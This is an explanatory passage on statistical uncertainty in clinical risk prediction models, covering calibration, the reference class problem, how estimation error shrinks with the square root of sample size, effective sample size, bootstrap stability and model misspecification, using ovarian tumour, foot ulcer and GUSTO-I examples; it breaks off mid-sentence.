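# Estimation, model, data and applicability uncertainty in clinical prediction, and how each shrinks with sample size

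## Predicted risk and the two basic kinds of uncertainty

A clinical prediction model is a formula or algorithm that turns a patient's characteristics (the predictors) into an estimated probability of a diagnosis or a future event (the outcome). Researchers build these models from the records of past patients (the training sample) for use with other patients (the target population). British family doctors, for example, use the QRISK3 model to estimate a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease when they discuss statins, and the CRASH model estimates the risk of death or severe disability after a traumatic brain injury. Medical journals publish thousands of new models every year (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025, *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*).

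Most models give each patient a single risk estimate. That estimate would have been different with a different training sample, modelling method or way of measuring, or with patients from another hospital. Statisticians want to know how much each of these affects one patient's estimate, and how much of the variation disappears as the training sample grows.

### What a risk of 12% states

Suppose an ultrasound scan shows that a 58-year-old woman has a tumour on one ovary, 70 mm across at its widest. About a fifth of it is solid tissue, and the scan shows no papillary projections (small outgrowths from the wall of a cyst) with blood flow. Her blood contains 40 units per litre of CA125, a protein whose level often rises in ovarian cancer. Her doctors want to know the probability that the tumour is malignant so they can decide whether to send her to a surgeon who specialises in gynaecological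 cancer.

Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, built models on exactly these six predictors, using patients from the University Hospitals in Leuven, Belgium. The plainest of their models is a logistic regression: a weighted sum of the predictors, which a fixed curve then converts into a probability. With their coefficients the sum is

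L = −11.70 + 0.03 × age + 1.16 × ln(diameter) + 2.26 × solid proportion + 0.70 × ln(CA125) + 0.67 × (tumours on both ovaries) + 2.41 × (papillary projections with blood flow)

where the last two predictors count as 1 if present and 0 if absent. For this patient L comes to about −2.0, and the conversion 1/(1 + e^−L) gives 0.12, or 12%.

The 12% means that among 100 women with the same six values, about 12 would have a malignant tumour and 88 a benign one. Riley and colleagues suggest that doctors explain risk to patients in this way. The conditional risk, r, is the true proportion among all patients in the target population with the same predictor values. The model's 12% is an estimate of r, which may actually be 7% or 20%.

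The patient and her doctors face two kinds of uncertainty. If somebody had examined 100,000 women with exactly her values and found 12% of the tumours malignant, her doctors would know r almost perfectly but still not know whether her own tumour was malignant. This is aleatoric uncertainty: not knowing whether the event will happen to this patient (or, for a diagnosis, whether the disease is already present) even if the conditional risk were known exactly. In reality, her doctors have only a formula derived from a limited number of rather different patients, so they do not know r either. Epistemic uncertainty is not knowing the conditional risk itself, or which model best gives it.

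A line of algebra separates the two. Code the outcome as 1 for malignant and 0 for benign, and let p be the model's estimate. Then the expected squared difference between outcome and estimate is

r(1 − r) + (r − p)²

The first term is aleatoric and the second epistemic. If r is 0.12 and the model gives 0.12, the total is 0.106, all of it aleatoric. If r is really 0.20 and the model still gives 0.12, the total is 0.160 + 0.0064. That error of eight percentage points could well change what the doctors do, but it adds only 4% to the expected squared error. One patient's outcome, malignant or benign, is therefore very weak evidence about whether her estimate of 12% was right.

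### Which patients are like her?

The definition of r refers to patients "with the same predictor values", so r depends on the choice of these six predictors. Suppose the patient now has a test for a faulty BRCA1 gene, which raises the risk of ovarian cancer. Suppose also that one in ten women with her six values carries the fault, and that 48% of the carriers and 8% of the others have a malignant tumour. (These figures are also invented.) The rate in the whole group is still 0.1 × 48% + 0.9 × 8% = 12%, but after the test her risk is 48% if she carries the fault and 8% if she doesn't. Nothing in her body has changed, and the 12% was a correct proportion for the group it described.

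The reference class problem is that a patient belongs to many groups with different event rates, so "the" risk of the individual depends on which group one counts in. The English logician John Venn described it in *The Logic of Chance* (1876 edition, excerpted in the 2014 blog post *John Venn on the Reference Class Problem*). Venn imagined trying to find the chance that John Smith, a man of fifty, will live to sixty-one. One could count how many men of fifty live that long, but Smith also has tuberculosis and was born in a northern climate, and each attribute puts him in another class with its own death rate. Venn found "no logical grounds of decision" between the classes.

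When the classes are nested, Venn recommended using the narrowest one that still contains enough people to give a stable proportion. This choice depends on sample size because each added attribute makes the class more like Smith but leaves fewer people in it. The rule fails when the classes merely overlap. In Venn's hypothetical example, nine in ten Englishmen suffer from living in Madeira and nine in ten consumptives benefit. These proportions aren't enough to predict what will happen to a consumptive Englishman, because he belongs to both classes and neither contains the other.

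The statistician Philip Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, uses "deep" risk to mean the value at which the proportion would settle as more attributes are added, and he sees little evidence that such a value exists. That evidence would be hard to collect, because as the description of a man gets more detailed, fewer people match it, until only he remains and the proportion is 0 or 1.

Dekkers and Mulder (2020), in *When will individuals meet their personalized probabilities?*, used this difficulty to criticise the ambitions of personalised medicine. They argued that perfect prediction, in which a model predicts who will get a disease, assumes that individual risks "in the relevant sense exist". They objected to such prediction on pragmatic, epistemic, conceptual and ontological grounds, so better data or computing would not answer their objection. The epidemiologist Anders Ahlbom (2020),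 in *Epidemiology is about disease in populations*, a commentary in the same journal, found the argument convincing and took it as a reminder that epidemiology studies populations. Barreñada and colleagues also state bluntly that truly individual risks do not exist.

Even if the patient has no risk of her own, a 12% estimate can still be uncertain, because it estimates a conditional risk. Once the six predictors and the target population are fixed, the proportion of malignant tumours among women with her predictor values is a fact about that population. Alan Hájek gives the philosophical version of this argument in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007). He argues that probability always relates an event to a condition, so the question "what is her risk?" is incomplete until the condition is specified. This dissolves what Hájek calls the metaphysical problem, but he concedes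 that the epistemological problem of which condition to use remains. For a doctor, that is the more pressing of the two.

Dawid reaches a similar position by considering forecasts. If a forecaster knows only which of nine score categories each offender falls into, the only forecasts that can pass every test against the outcomes are the actual reoffending rates in each category. With more information the right forecasts change, and the old ones are averages of the new, as 12% was the average of 48% and 8%. This does not require nature to be random, so somebody who believes that full knowledge of a tumour's cells would settle the diagnosis can still hold that the risk is 12% given six predictors.

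Hardly any two women have exactly the same age, diameter, solid proportion and CA125, so in any real hospital the patient may be the only woman with her values. Her conditional risk is then the proportion with the outcome that one would approach in an ever larger population of the same kind, and a model can estimate it only by using data from women who differ somewhat from her. How it uses those data is a modelling choice. Dawid therefore distinguishes an "individualized" risk, which is the frequency in a group that resembles the patient, from an "individual" risk, which would be the patient's own. Clinical prediction models provide individualized risks.

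### How researchers judge a model

The usual tests of a model assess its predictions across groups of patients. One of these tests, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), measures how well the model ranks patients by risk. It is the probability that the model gives a random patient with the outcome a higher risk than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. For example, 40 malignant and 60 benign tumours form 2,400 pairs of one malignant and one benign tumour, and a model with an AUROC of 0.90 gives the malignant tumour the higher risk in 2,160 of them. Because the AUROC depends only on the order of the estimates, halving every estimate would leave it unchanged, even though a 12% estimate would become 6%.

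Calibration, which ranking does not measure, is the agreement between estimated risks and observed proportions in groups of patients. Riley and colleagues give the example of a model that estimates the risk of breast cancer returning within five years. When researchers checked it on new patients, those with an estimated risk of 20% had an actual risk between 25% and 45%, so the model probably underestimated their risk.

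Steyerberg (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Patient-level Predictions*, a workshop lecture, distinguishes four levels of calibration:

- Mean calibration: the average estimate equals the overall proportion of patients with the outcome.
- Weak calibration: in addition, the estimates are on the whole neither too extreme nor too timid.
- Moderate calibration: among all patients who receive an estimate of 12%, 12% have the outcome, and likewise for every other value.
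- Strong calibration: the estimate is right for every combination of predictor values.

Steyerberg calls strong calibration a utopia, but it is the kind the patient cares about. Moderate calibration means only that 12% of all women with a 12% estimate have a malignant tumour. That group includes younger women with larger tumours and older women with smaller ones. Half of them could have a conditional risk of 4% and the other half 20%, and the calibration plot would still look perfect.

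A forecaster can also be perfectly calibrated without knowing anything about which days will be rainy. In Dawid's example, it rains on half the days, and a weather forecaster announces a 50% chance of rain every evening. Over the year this forecaster is perfectly calibrated, and so is a colleague who always says 0% or 100% and is always right.

The third notion is the decision threshold, the risk at or above which doctors take a clinical action. UK guidelines have set it at 10% for statins (Pate, Emsley and colleagues, 2019, *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making*), and 10% is also a common threshold in ovarian tumour diagnosis. The standard way to justify such a figure is to compare harms. A doctor who refers patients whose risk is 10% or more treats one missed cancer as being as bad as nine unnecessary referrals. Our patient's 12% is above the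 threshold, but a model that gave her 9% would have put her below it.

### Good for the group, unsettled for the patient

A model can do well on all of these measures and still leave an individual patient's predicted risk almost undetermined. Imagine, for example, a thousand women with ovarian tumours in four groups of 250. Model A uses only whether a woman is older or younger, and model B uses only whether her CA125 is high or low.

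| Group | Malignant | Model A (age) | Model B (CA125) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older, high CA125 | 24% | 18% | 18% |
| Older, low CA125 | 12% | 18% | 8% |
| Younger, high CA125 | 12% | 8% | 18% |
| Younger, low CA125 | 4% | 8% | 8% |

Models A and B each assign a risk of 18% to 500 women and 8% to another 500, and in every group the proportion with a malignant tumour exactly matches the predicted risk. Both models have an AUROC of 0.61, so they perform equally well on the usual tests. However, an older woman with a low CA125 gets 18% from A and 8% from B, so with a threshold of 10% she would be referred to a specialist only if A were used. The models disagree because they group her with different women. A larger training sample would not resolve this, since each model's predictions already match the proportions in its own groups.

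These toy models rank patients badly, but the same trouble occurs in models that rank them well. Barreñada and colleagues found that predictions for individual patients varied widely between ovarian tumour models whose average AUROC was above 0.9.

Altman and Royston asked in 2000 what it means to validate a prognostic model, and proposed examining statistical and clinical validity separately. People generally take validation to mean that the model works satisfactorily for patients other than those who supplied the data, which is a judgment about a group. Barreñada and colleagues, citing Altman and Royston, write that practitioners commonly ignore the trustworthiness of individual estimates and that researchers rarely evaluate it. Pate and colleagues had made the same complaint about cardiovascular models, which researchers assess on populations but doctors use on one person at a time. More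 recently, *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2026) added a third requirement to good ranking and good calibration, that a patient's estimate should stay relatively stable when developers retrain the model.

A model that works well for a group is still useful. A hospital that refers patients using a well-calibrated model may find more cancers with fewer needless operations, even if an equally good model would have referred somewhat different women. But the patient with the 12% risk wants to know how much her own predicted risk would have changed if the model's developers had used data from other patients or made other choices.

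### Four sources of epistemic uncertainty

Barreñada and colleagues' categories give four sources of epistemic uncertainty, although other authors divide it differently. Estimation uncertainty is the variation in a risk estimate that comes from training on one finite sample rather than another of the same size from the same population. Model uncertainty comes from choices of model class, predictors, transformations and tuning. Data uncertainty comes from how researchers and hospitals define, measure and record the predictors and the outcome, and from how they fill in missing values. Population uncertainty comes from differences between places, patient groups and periods. Data and population uncertainty together make up applicability uncertainty. All four can change the patient's 12% predicted risk, and each can be tested by how it changes as n, the number of patients in the training sample,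 grows.

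## Estimation uncertainty and the square root of the sample size

If the Leuven researchers drew their training sample a thousand times and fit the same logistic regression to each sample, the coefficients would differ a little every time, and the 58-year-old patient's estimated risk might be 10% or 15% instead of 12%. The spread of her thousand estimates is the estimation uncertainty. It is often measured by the 95% range, the distance between the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the estimates.

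Estimation uncertainty concerns only how far an estimate is from the value that the same method would reach with unlimited patients, so estimates with a small spread can still be wrong. If a hospital gave every woman the average risk in its training sample, the thousand estimates for this patient would hardly differ, but all of them would be wrong unless her conditional risk happened to be average.

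Riley and Collins (2023), in *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, simulated a population in which half the people have the outcome and a single predictor determines the risk. They added ten noise predictors and drew 1,000 training samples. They fitted a lasso, a form of logistic regression that pulls coefficients towards zero and drops some predictors, to each sample, then applied all 1,000 models to the same 100,000 people. When each sample held 100 people, one person with a true risk of about 50% received estimates from 14% to 85%. With 5,000 people per sample, the estimates for such a person were still off by up to about ten percentage points.

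Riley and Collins use this simulation to separate four levels of stability. The lowest level is the model's average estimate over the whole population. For 95% of the models, that average fell between 42% and 58% when samples held 100 people, and between 49% and 51% when they held 5,000. The second level is the whole distribution of estimates, which determines whether the calibration plot looks good. The third is the average estimate within a subgroup. Among people with a low value of the real predictor, it varied mainly between 10% and 30% when samples held 100 people. The highest level is the individual's estimate, which varies most because averaging over many people cancels errors that remain in a single person's estimate. Riley and Collins ask for stability at the two lowest levels as a bare minimum, but argue that models meant to guide individuals should be stable at all four.

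### Where the square root comes from

For logistic regression, we can derive the size of the spread. The patient's predictor values form a row x = (1, x₁, x₂, …), where the 1 multiplies the constant term, and the coefficients form a column β. Her log-odds are L = xβ.

Each patient in the training sample adds information about the coefficients. For a patient with risk p, the amount is p(1 − p)x′x, a table of numbers in which x′ is x written as a column. A patient whose outcome was nearly certain in advance adds little, because p(1 − p) is then close to zero. Averaging this table over the population gives I, the information from a typical patient, and n patients contribute n times as much.

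The statistical theory of maximum likelihood, the standard way of fitting such models, then gives the variances and covariances of the estimated coefficients. For reasonably large n they are approximately the inverse of the total information, I⁻¹/n. Since L is a weighted sum of the coefficients, its variance is

Var(L) = x I⁻¹ x′ / n

and a 95% interval for the log-odds is L ± 1.96 × √(x I⁻¹ x′ / n). The curve 1/(1 + e^−L) converts both ends into risks.

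Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size*, wrote the variance in this form to separate the number of patients from everything else. The quantity x I⁻¹ x′ depends on the patient, the predictors and the population, but not on how many people the researchers recruit. The width of the interval is therefore proportional to 1/√n, so four times as many patients halve it and a hundred times as many cut it to a tenth. This rule is exact for this formula on the log-odds scale and very nearly true for risks once the interval is fairly narrow.

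In the simplest case the model has no predictors, so x is just 1 and I is p(1 − p). If the risk is 10%, I is 0.09. With 400 patients the variance is 1/(400 × 0.09) = 1/36, the standard error is 1/6, and the log-odds are −2.20 ± 0.33. In terms of risk, the interval runs from 7.4% to 13.4%. With 1,600 patients it runs from 8.6% to 11.6%, half as wide. Halving it again takes 6,400 patients. The first 1,200 extra patients narrow the interval by three percentage points, and the next 4,800 by only one and a half.

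### Unusual patients and the effective sample size

The quantity x I⁻¹ x′ is larger for patients whose predictor values are rare, and a model for diabetic foot ulcers shows by how much. It has three yes-or-no predictors: whether the patient fails to feel a nylon filament pressed against the foot, whether a foot pulse is missing, and whether the patient has had an ulcer or amputation before. The log-odds of an ulcer within two years are

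L = −3.81 + 1.11 × (no feeling) + 0.70 × (missing pulse) + 1.95 × (previous ulcer or amputation)

A patient with all three signs has log-odds of −0.05, which is a risk of 49%. Only 2.1% of the patients used to develop the model had all three. With these coefficients and the frequencies that Riley and colleagues list, x I⁻¹ x′ is about 90. With a development sample of 453 patients, the interval for this patient would run from 28% to 70%, while the average interval would be only eight percentage points wide.

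The effective sample size puts the same fact into a form that a patient may find easier to grasp. Thomassen, le Cessie and colleagues (2023), in *Effective sample size*, started from an imaginary study that simply counts outcomes among n* patients with identical predictor values. The proportion in that study has variance p(1 − p)/n*. Setting this equal to the variance of the model's estimate and solving for n* gives

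n* = p(1 − p) / Var(estimate)

The model's estimate is as precise as the observed proportion among n* patients like this one. For logistic regression, n* is approximately n / [p(1 − p) × x I⁻¹ x′], so it grows in proportion to n, and the standard error of the estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

For the diabetic patient with three signs, n* is about 453/(0.25 × 90) = 20. A sample of 453 would contain only nine or ten patients with all three signs, so about half of the precision comes from patients with one or two signs. The model uses their data by assuming that the effects of the signs add up on the log-odds scale. If the risk with all three signs is much higher than that sum implies, the interval is too narrow and in the wrong place, and the effective sample size does not reflect either problem. Thomassen and colleagues make the effective sample size conditional on the model being correct.

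One study included 1,214 heart attack patients, of whom 28 arrived at hospital in shock. In a logistic model with age and shock as predictors, the effective sample size for those 28 ranged from 22 to 56. Telling such a patient that the estimate comes from a study of 1,214 people would be true but misleading. When the researchers left shock out of the model, these patients' effective sample sizes were much higher, but only because the model then treated them like everybody else of their age. Where the estimated risk is close to zero, the effective sample size can exceed the number of patients in the study, because the logistic curve flattens there and the estimate varies little.

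In linear regression, the harmonic mean (an average that gives more weight to small values) of the effective sample sizes of patients in the training data equals n divided by the number of coefficients. The same holds to a good approximation in logistic regression, so each added predictor makes the estimates for typical patients less precise. If a patient's effective sample size is very low, one option is to give no estimate.

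### Resampling a single sample

Researchers have only one training sample and don't know x I⁻¹ x′ exactly. If their model is more complicated than a plain regression, the formula may not apply at all. Bootstrapping avoids both problems by treating the sample as if it were the population. The researchers draw n patients from their own n patients with replacement, so that some appear twice or more and about 37% not at all. They build a new model on this sample, repeating every step of the original procedure, including any predictor selection and tuning. They then apply the new model to the original patients and store the estimates. Riley and Collins recommend repeating this at least 200 times. The percentiles of each patient's estimates give the 95% range.

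Riley, Pate and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness*, used data from GUSTO-I, a trial of clot-dissolving treatments for heart attacks. Of the 40,830 patients in the data, 2,851 (7%) died within 30 days. The researchers fitted a lasso regression with eight predictors to all the patients, and then fitted the same kind of model to a random 500 of them, 35 of whom died.

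| | 40,830 patients | 500 patients |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC in the training data | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Alternative estimates for a patient at 20% | about 15% to 25% | about 0% to 80% |
| Average shift between original and bootstrap estimate | 0.28 points | 2.3 points |
| Largest average shift for any patient | 2.7 points | 14 points |

The full dataset is 82 times as large, so the square-root rule predicts an average shift nine times smaller, and the observed shift was eight times smaller. The instability of the model built on 500 patients was not visible in its AUROC, which was slightly higher than the large model's. Across the smaller model's bootstrap versions, 95% of the AUROCs lay between 0.77 and 0.82, so the ranking of patients was fairly stable while the risk estimates were not.

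Riley and colleagues use the same two datasets in a paper that argues for showing uncertainty to doctors. They built 10,000 bootstrap models for each dataset and tracked the predictions for five patients. In the small dataset, one patient's estimated risk of dying within a month was 24%, with a 95% interval from about 8% to 58%. Most doctors would treat a patient with an 8% risk quite differently from one with a 58% risk.

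The bootstrap imitates drawing new samples from the population that supplied the original one, so if that population contains no patients from another country, resampling cannot add them. Some steps of model building, such as a statistician looking at a plot and choosing a curve, are hard to automate and therefore hard to repeat 200 times. Riley and Collins call the resulting intervals stability intervals rather than confidence intervals, because the term "confidence interval" implies that a true value probably lies inside, and they doubt that any fitted model is true.

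Researchers can also do the calculation before they build a model. Riley and colleagues took records of 20,413 intensive care patients at a Boston hospital, 17% of whom developed acute kidney injury, and assumed a logistic model with nine predictors. They then used the formula to calculate the width of each patient's interval. The average width was 2.7 percentage points with all 20,413 patients and 17 points with 511, the minimum that a standard sample size formula recommends. With 511 patients, someone with a true risk of 20% would typically have an interval from about 10% to 40%. The average width is 6.3 times larger with the smaller sample, which matches the ratio between the square roots of the sample sizes. This is not an independent test, because the formula used to calculate the widths guarantees the match. The widths also rest on the strong assumption that a standardised change in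 any predictor has the same effect on risk.

The same exercise shows how an average can hide much less precise predictions for one group. When Riley and colleagues added ethnicity to the predictors, the recommended minimum rose to 795 patients, of whom about 20 would be Asian. The average interval was then 13 points wide for white patients and 35 for Asian patients. Without ethnicity in the model, the widths were about equal, but if the groups differ in risk, that model gives both of them precise estimates of the wrong risk.

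### How many patients are enough?

Until recently, researchers who calculated a sample size for a prediction model aimed for the two lower levels of stability. One criterion requires a sample large enough to estimate the overall risk precisely. Estimating a proportion near 50% to within five percentage points takes 1.96² × 0.25/0.05² = 385 people, the minimum sample size in Riley and Collins's simulation.

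Another criterion limits overfitting, the tendency of a model to learn the accidents of its training sample along with the real pattern. An overfitted model gives estimates that are too extreme: its high risks are too high and its low risks too low. The calibration slope measures this in new patients. It is 1 when the spread of the estimated log-odds is right and falls below 1 when they are too extreme. A common target is an expected slope of 0.9, and the formula for it is

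n = P / [(S − 1) × ln(1 − R²/S)]

where P is the number of coefficients, S the target slope, and R² (in the Cox–Snell version) a measure of how much of the outcome the predictors explain. With seven coefficients, a target of 0.9 and an R² of 0.08, which suits the GUSTO-I data, n is 752. A further criterion, that the model's fit should not look much better in its own training data than it really is, seldom needs a larger n.

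The formula uses an approximation in which the slope falls short of 1 by P divided by a statistic proportional to n. Overfitting therefore falls as 1/n, so ten times as much data cuts it to a tenth. The spread in an individual's estimate falls as 1/√n, so the same increase cuts it only to about a third. A sample can thus satisfy the formula and still leave individual estimates imprecise. When Riley and Collins fitted a lasso to 752 GUSTO-I patients, patients with an estimate of 40% had bootstrap estimates from about 20% to 60%.

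Pavlou, Omar and Ambler (2025), in *Formalising Sample Size Calculations for the Development of Risk Prediction Models*, report that the formula gives samples too small for its own purpose when the predictors separate people well. Researchers may need to add 20% when the AUROC is 0.8, 50% when it is 0.85 and 100% when it is 0.9. Pavlou and colleagues also object to targeting an average slope, because a researcher builds only one model, and its slope may be far from 0.9 even if the average over many hypothetical samples is 0.9. In their simulations with an AUROC of 0.7, an outcome in 10% of people and four predictors, samples of the recommended size gave a slope between 0.85 and 1.15 only 54% of the time. Raising this to 80% took 2.7 times as many people. With 18 or more predictors, the two calculations gave similar sample sizes because the standard formula already gives large samples there.

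The newer approach sets n by the precision of individual risks. Riley and colleagues rearrange the variance formula to get

n = x I⁻¹ x′ / V

where V is the largest variance in the log-odds that the researchers will accept for a patient with values x. They apply this to every kind of patient and see who needs the most data. In the foot ulcer example, the standard criteria asked for 453 patients. To make every interval ten percentage points wide or less takes 9,126, and the patients with a risk of 49% drive that number. Their interval is 42 points wide with 453 patients, and the sample is 20 times as large, so the square-root rule predicts 42/4.5, or about nine points.

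That much precision may be unnecessary. Doctors consider preventive treatment for foot ulcers at a risk of about 6%, and an interval from 28% to 70% is well above that, so Riley and colleagues think 453 patients are enough for this decision. If the threshold were 20%, they would worry more about patients whose risk is 13%, and 1,224 patients would narrow that group's interval to 15 percentage points.

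Before the data exist, these calculations require guesses about the coefficients, the overall risk, and how often each combination of predictor values occurs. Pavlou and colleagues note that calculations for individual risks depend more on these guesses than calculations for group measures do. For methods without a formula, researchers can use simulation instead, but it is slower and they must specify the whole population.

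### The same patients and a different random seed

Most of the evidence so far comes from formulas or from bootstrapping a single dataset. In *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, Miller and Blume came closer to the original thought experiment. They simulated a population with five predictors, three of them informative, and trained 100 models of each type, each on a fresh sample. For each person in a fixed set of 10,000, they measured the 95% range of the models' estimates, first with training samples of 500 people and then with 5,000.

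Some of the models were logistic regressions, which differed in flexibility and in how the computer found the coefficients. Others were neural networks, which pass the predictors through one or two layers of simple units and can represent almost any curve. The smaller network had 281 parameters and the larger had 33,841, compared with six for the plain logistic regression.

Miller and Blume then kept one training sample fixed and changed only the random seed, the number that starts a computer's random choices. The seed determines a network's initial weights and the order in which it is trained on the patients, so a new seed leads to a somewhat different network even with the same patients. The table shows the 95% ranges for people with a true risk between 40% and 50%, where the spread was near its widest.

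| Model | New samples, n = 500 | New samples, n = 5,000 | New seeds, n = 500 | New seeds, n = 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.260 | 0.081 | 0 | 0 |
| Logistic regression with squares and products of predictors | 0.407 | 0.130 | 0 | 0 |
| Logistic regression, random fitting procedure | 0.240 | 0.114 | 0.083 | 0.105 |
| Neural network, one layer | 0.389 | 0.128 | 0.107 | 0.069 |
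| Neural network, two layers | 0.491 | 0.154 | 0.137 | 0.093 |

Ten times as many people should divide the range by √10, or 3.16. The range fell by a factor of 3.2 for plain logistic regression, and by factors of 3.0 and 3.2 for the two networks. The square-root rule held even for a model with far more parameters than patients, though that network's ranges were nearly twice as wide as the regression's at both sizes. The usual measures did not show these differences, and with 5,000 people every model classified about 74% correctly.

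The effect on decisions was large only near the threshold, which Miller and Blume set at about 53%. Among people with a true risk of 40% to 50%, two logistic regressions fitted to different samples of 500 put a person on opposite sides of the threshold 30% of the time. For the two-layer network, the figure was 40%. With samples of 5,000, the figures fell to 10% and 16%. Miller and Blume repeated the study on GUSTO-I, where the networks again varied more than logistic regression. Predictions varied most for high-risk patients, whose risks were well above the 7% threshold, so the variation didn't necessarily change their classification.

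With training samples of 500, Miller and Blume found much less variation from random seeds than from resampling the training data, although they describe the two as comparable in size. The seed ranges of 0.107 and 0.137 are a little over a quarter of the ranges from new samples. Because independent sources of variation add up as variances, the seed accounts for roughly 8% of the total variance. Their description fits better at 5,000, where the seed ranges of 0.069 and 0.093 are 54% and 60% of the ranges from new samples, or about a third of the variance. The seed's share grew because ten times as much data narrowed the seed ranges only by a factor of about 1.5. These figures come from a single training sample of each size, so another sample could give somewhat different ones.

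The logistic regression with a random fitting procedure is the clearest exception to the square-root rule. Its range fell only from 0.240 to 0.114, and with 5,000 people, changing only the seed produced a range nearly as large. The procedure, stochastic gradient descent, adjusts the coefficients using data from a few patients at a time and can stop slightly short of the best values or beyond them. Adding patients doesn't fix this, but a better optimiser does. The plain logistic regression has a seed range of zero because its fitting procedure always reaches the same coefficients from the same data. For a network, averaging the estimates from many seeds would remove most of this part of the spread, which would take more computing but no more patients.

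This kind of variation is hard to classify because it comes neither from the patients nor from a deliberate decision. *Empirical Evidence of the Hidden Costs of Overparameterization*, a conference paper on the same problem, found that instability came from the fitting routine, the architecture and the computational settings, as well as from the size and noisiness of the data.

### Where the rule fails

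The derivation assumes a model with a fixed list of coefficients. Many machine learning methods have no such list and become more detailed as data arrive. A decision tree divides patients by a series of questions ("Is CA125 above 35?") until each group is small, then estimates a patient's risk as the proportion of their group with the outcome. A random forest averages hundreds of such trees. With more patients, the trees can divide them into more specific groups, but each group may not contain more patients, so the extra data go partly towards finer groups instead of more precise estimates.

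Suppose a method estimates a patient's risk from other patients with similar values, and narrows its definition of "similar" at the best possible rate as n grows. In textbook theory, if risk varies smoothly with six predictors, the error falls as n to the power −1/5. Halving the error then takes 32 times as many patients, compared with four times as many for a logistic regression. The spread also shrank more slowly for tree-based models than for regression in the ovarian tumour data of Barreñada and colleagues.

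Effective sample sizes show how large the differences between methods can be. Thomassen, Hackmann and colleagues (2025), in *Effective sample size for individual risk predictions*, extended the measure to machine learning by using the bootstrap in place of the formula to estimate the variance. They fitted five kinds of model to the same 23,034 American patients in GUSTO-I, with the same predictors. The median effective sample sizes were:

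- Logistic regression: 2,532.
- Elastic net, a regression that shrinks coefficients much as the lasso does: 1,930.
- XGBoost, which adds up many small trees, each correcting the ones before it: 353.
- Neural network: 193.
- Random forest: 4.

In patients from other countries, all five models had an AUROC of 0.82 or 0.83. For a patient with an estimate of 12%, an effective sample size of 2,532 means a standard error of 0.6 percentage points, 193 means 2.3 points and 4 means 16 points. The random forest used the software's default settings, so its result is a reason to be cautious about that common practice, but not necessarily about all forests. When Riley and Collins fitted a forest with default settings to 752 GUSTO-I patients, the bootstrap estimates differed from the original estimates by 4.7 points on average. Limiting each tree to three levels of splits reduced the difference to 1.9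 points, the same as for the lasso. Holding back 300 of the 752 patients to recalibrate the forest raised the difference again to 4.5 points, largely because fewer patients were left to build the forest.

The ordinary bootstrap is less reliable for these methods. In simulations by Thomassen and colleagues where the true effective sample size was known, it greatly overstated the value for random forests and understated it for neural networks. A variant that keeps the same patients but draws new outcomes from the fitted model came closer to the true value for all five methods. The figures above come from that variant.

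The square-root rule also fails when predictors are chosen by looking at the data. The formula treats the list of predictors as fixed, but a predictor with a modest effect may enter the model in one sample and drop out in the next, which sharply changes the estimates for patients with unusual values of that predictor. A bootstrap that repeats the selection captures this variation, but the formula applied to the final model does not. Altman and Andersen found in 1989 that intervals from such a bootstrap were markedly wider than those from the final model alone. With more patients, strong predictors are selected every time and the rule is approximately right for them, but selection becomes unstable for weaker predictors that were previously too faint to be chosen at all.

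Riley and Collins tested how extra candidate predictors affect uncertainty by adding 20 columns of random noise to the seven real predictors in their 752 patients. When they forced all 27 into a logistic regression, patients with an estimate of 30% had a 95% interval from about 5% to 70%. The lasso, which is designed to discard useless predictors, only narrowed the interval to 10% to 60%, because it selected some of the noise and left out some of the real predictors.

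OHDSI, an international network that analyses health records in a common format, nevertheless often recommends a "kitchen sink" approach, in which all recorded characteristics are candidates and the lasso selects among them. People justify it by its higher AUROC. In the conference poster *High AUROC, high instability*, Vereijken, Reps and colleagues compared this approach with a list of 51 predictors and with age and sex alone. They predicted colorectal cancer, dementia and lung cancer in two large databases, with between 350 and 5,000 outcome events in the training sample, and built 200 bootstrap models at each size. They concluded that the kitchen-sink approach increases overfitting and makes individual estimates less stable. A shorter list gives steadier estimates, but it also puts patients with different risks into the same group.

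## Model uncertainty and the choices behind a model

Model uncertainty is the variation in a risk estimate caused by the dozens of decisions researchers make when building a model. They choose the class of model, the predictors and their transformations, and the procedure for selecting predictors. A model may use anywhere from two predictors to every column in the database. Researchers also tune the model, which means setting how closely it follows its training data.

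The regression that gives the 58-year-old woman a risk of 12% assumes that the log-odds rise in a straight line with age. For their main analysis, the Leuven researchers preferred a model with smooth curves for age, diameter, solid proportion and CA125. They could also have sorted CA125 into "normal" and "raised", let the effect of solid tissue depend on age, or fitted a random forest. Any of these choices could have changed her estimated risk, but readers usually see only the published model.

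### What more patients do to a disagreement

Suppose two researchers use the same six predictors and methods flexible enough to follow any smooth pattern. Once the predictors and the population are fixed, the patient has only one conditional risk. If the researchers adjust the settings as the data grow, so that each estimate uses more patients who are also more similar to her, both estimates approach that risk and the disagreement disappears, though more slowly than under the square-root rule. At the textbook rate for a smooth function of six predictors, two estimates that differ by ten percentage points with 1,000 patients would still differ by about five with 32,000, and by two or three with a million. A network of fixed size, or a forest whose settings never change, may not converge at all.

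Most clinical models are more rigid than this. Suppose the risk of malignancy rises evenly with a woman's rank on some blood marker, from 2% for the lowest values to 38% for the highest. One researcher splits the marker at its median and records only "low" or "high". The model can then give only two risks, 11% and 29%, which are the averages of the two halves. A woman at the 49th percentile has a conditional risk of 19.6%, but the model gives her 11%. With 400 patients, the 95% interval for her estimate runs from about 7% to 15%. With 10,000 it runs from 10% to 12%, and with a million from 10.9% to 11.1%. The interval narrows according to the square-root rule, but it narrows around 11% instead of 19.6%. A model in which risk rises in a straight line would approach 19.6%, so more data would not close the 8.6-point gap between the two models. The split model would also pass a calibration check,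 because 11% of the women with an estimate of 11% do have a malignant tumour.

The economist Halbert White proved the general result in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, a 1982 paper in Econometrica. Maximum likelihood picks the coefficients that make the observed outcomes most probable. If no coefficients reproduce the true risks, the estimates still settle down as n grows, on the version of the model that is closest to the truth. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a patient with conditional risk r and estimate p, it is

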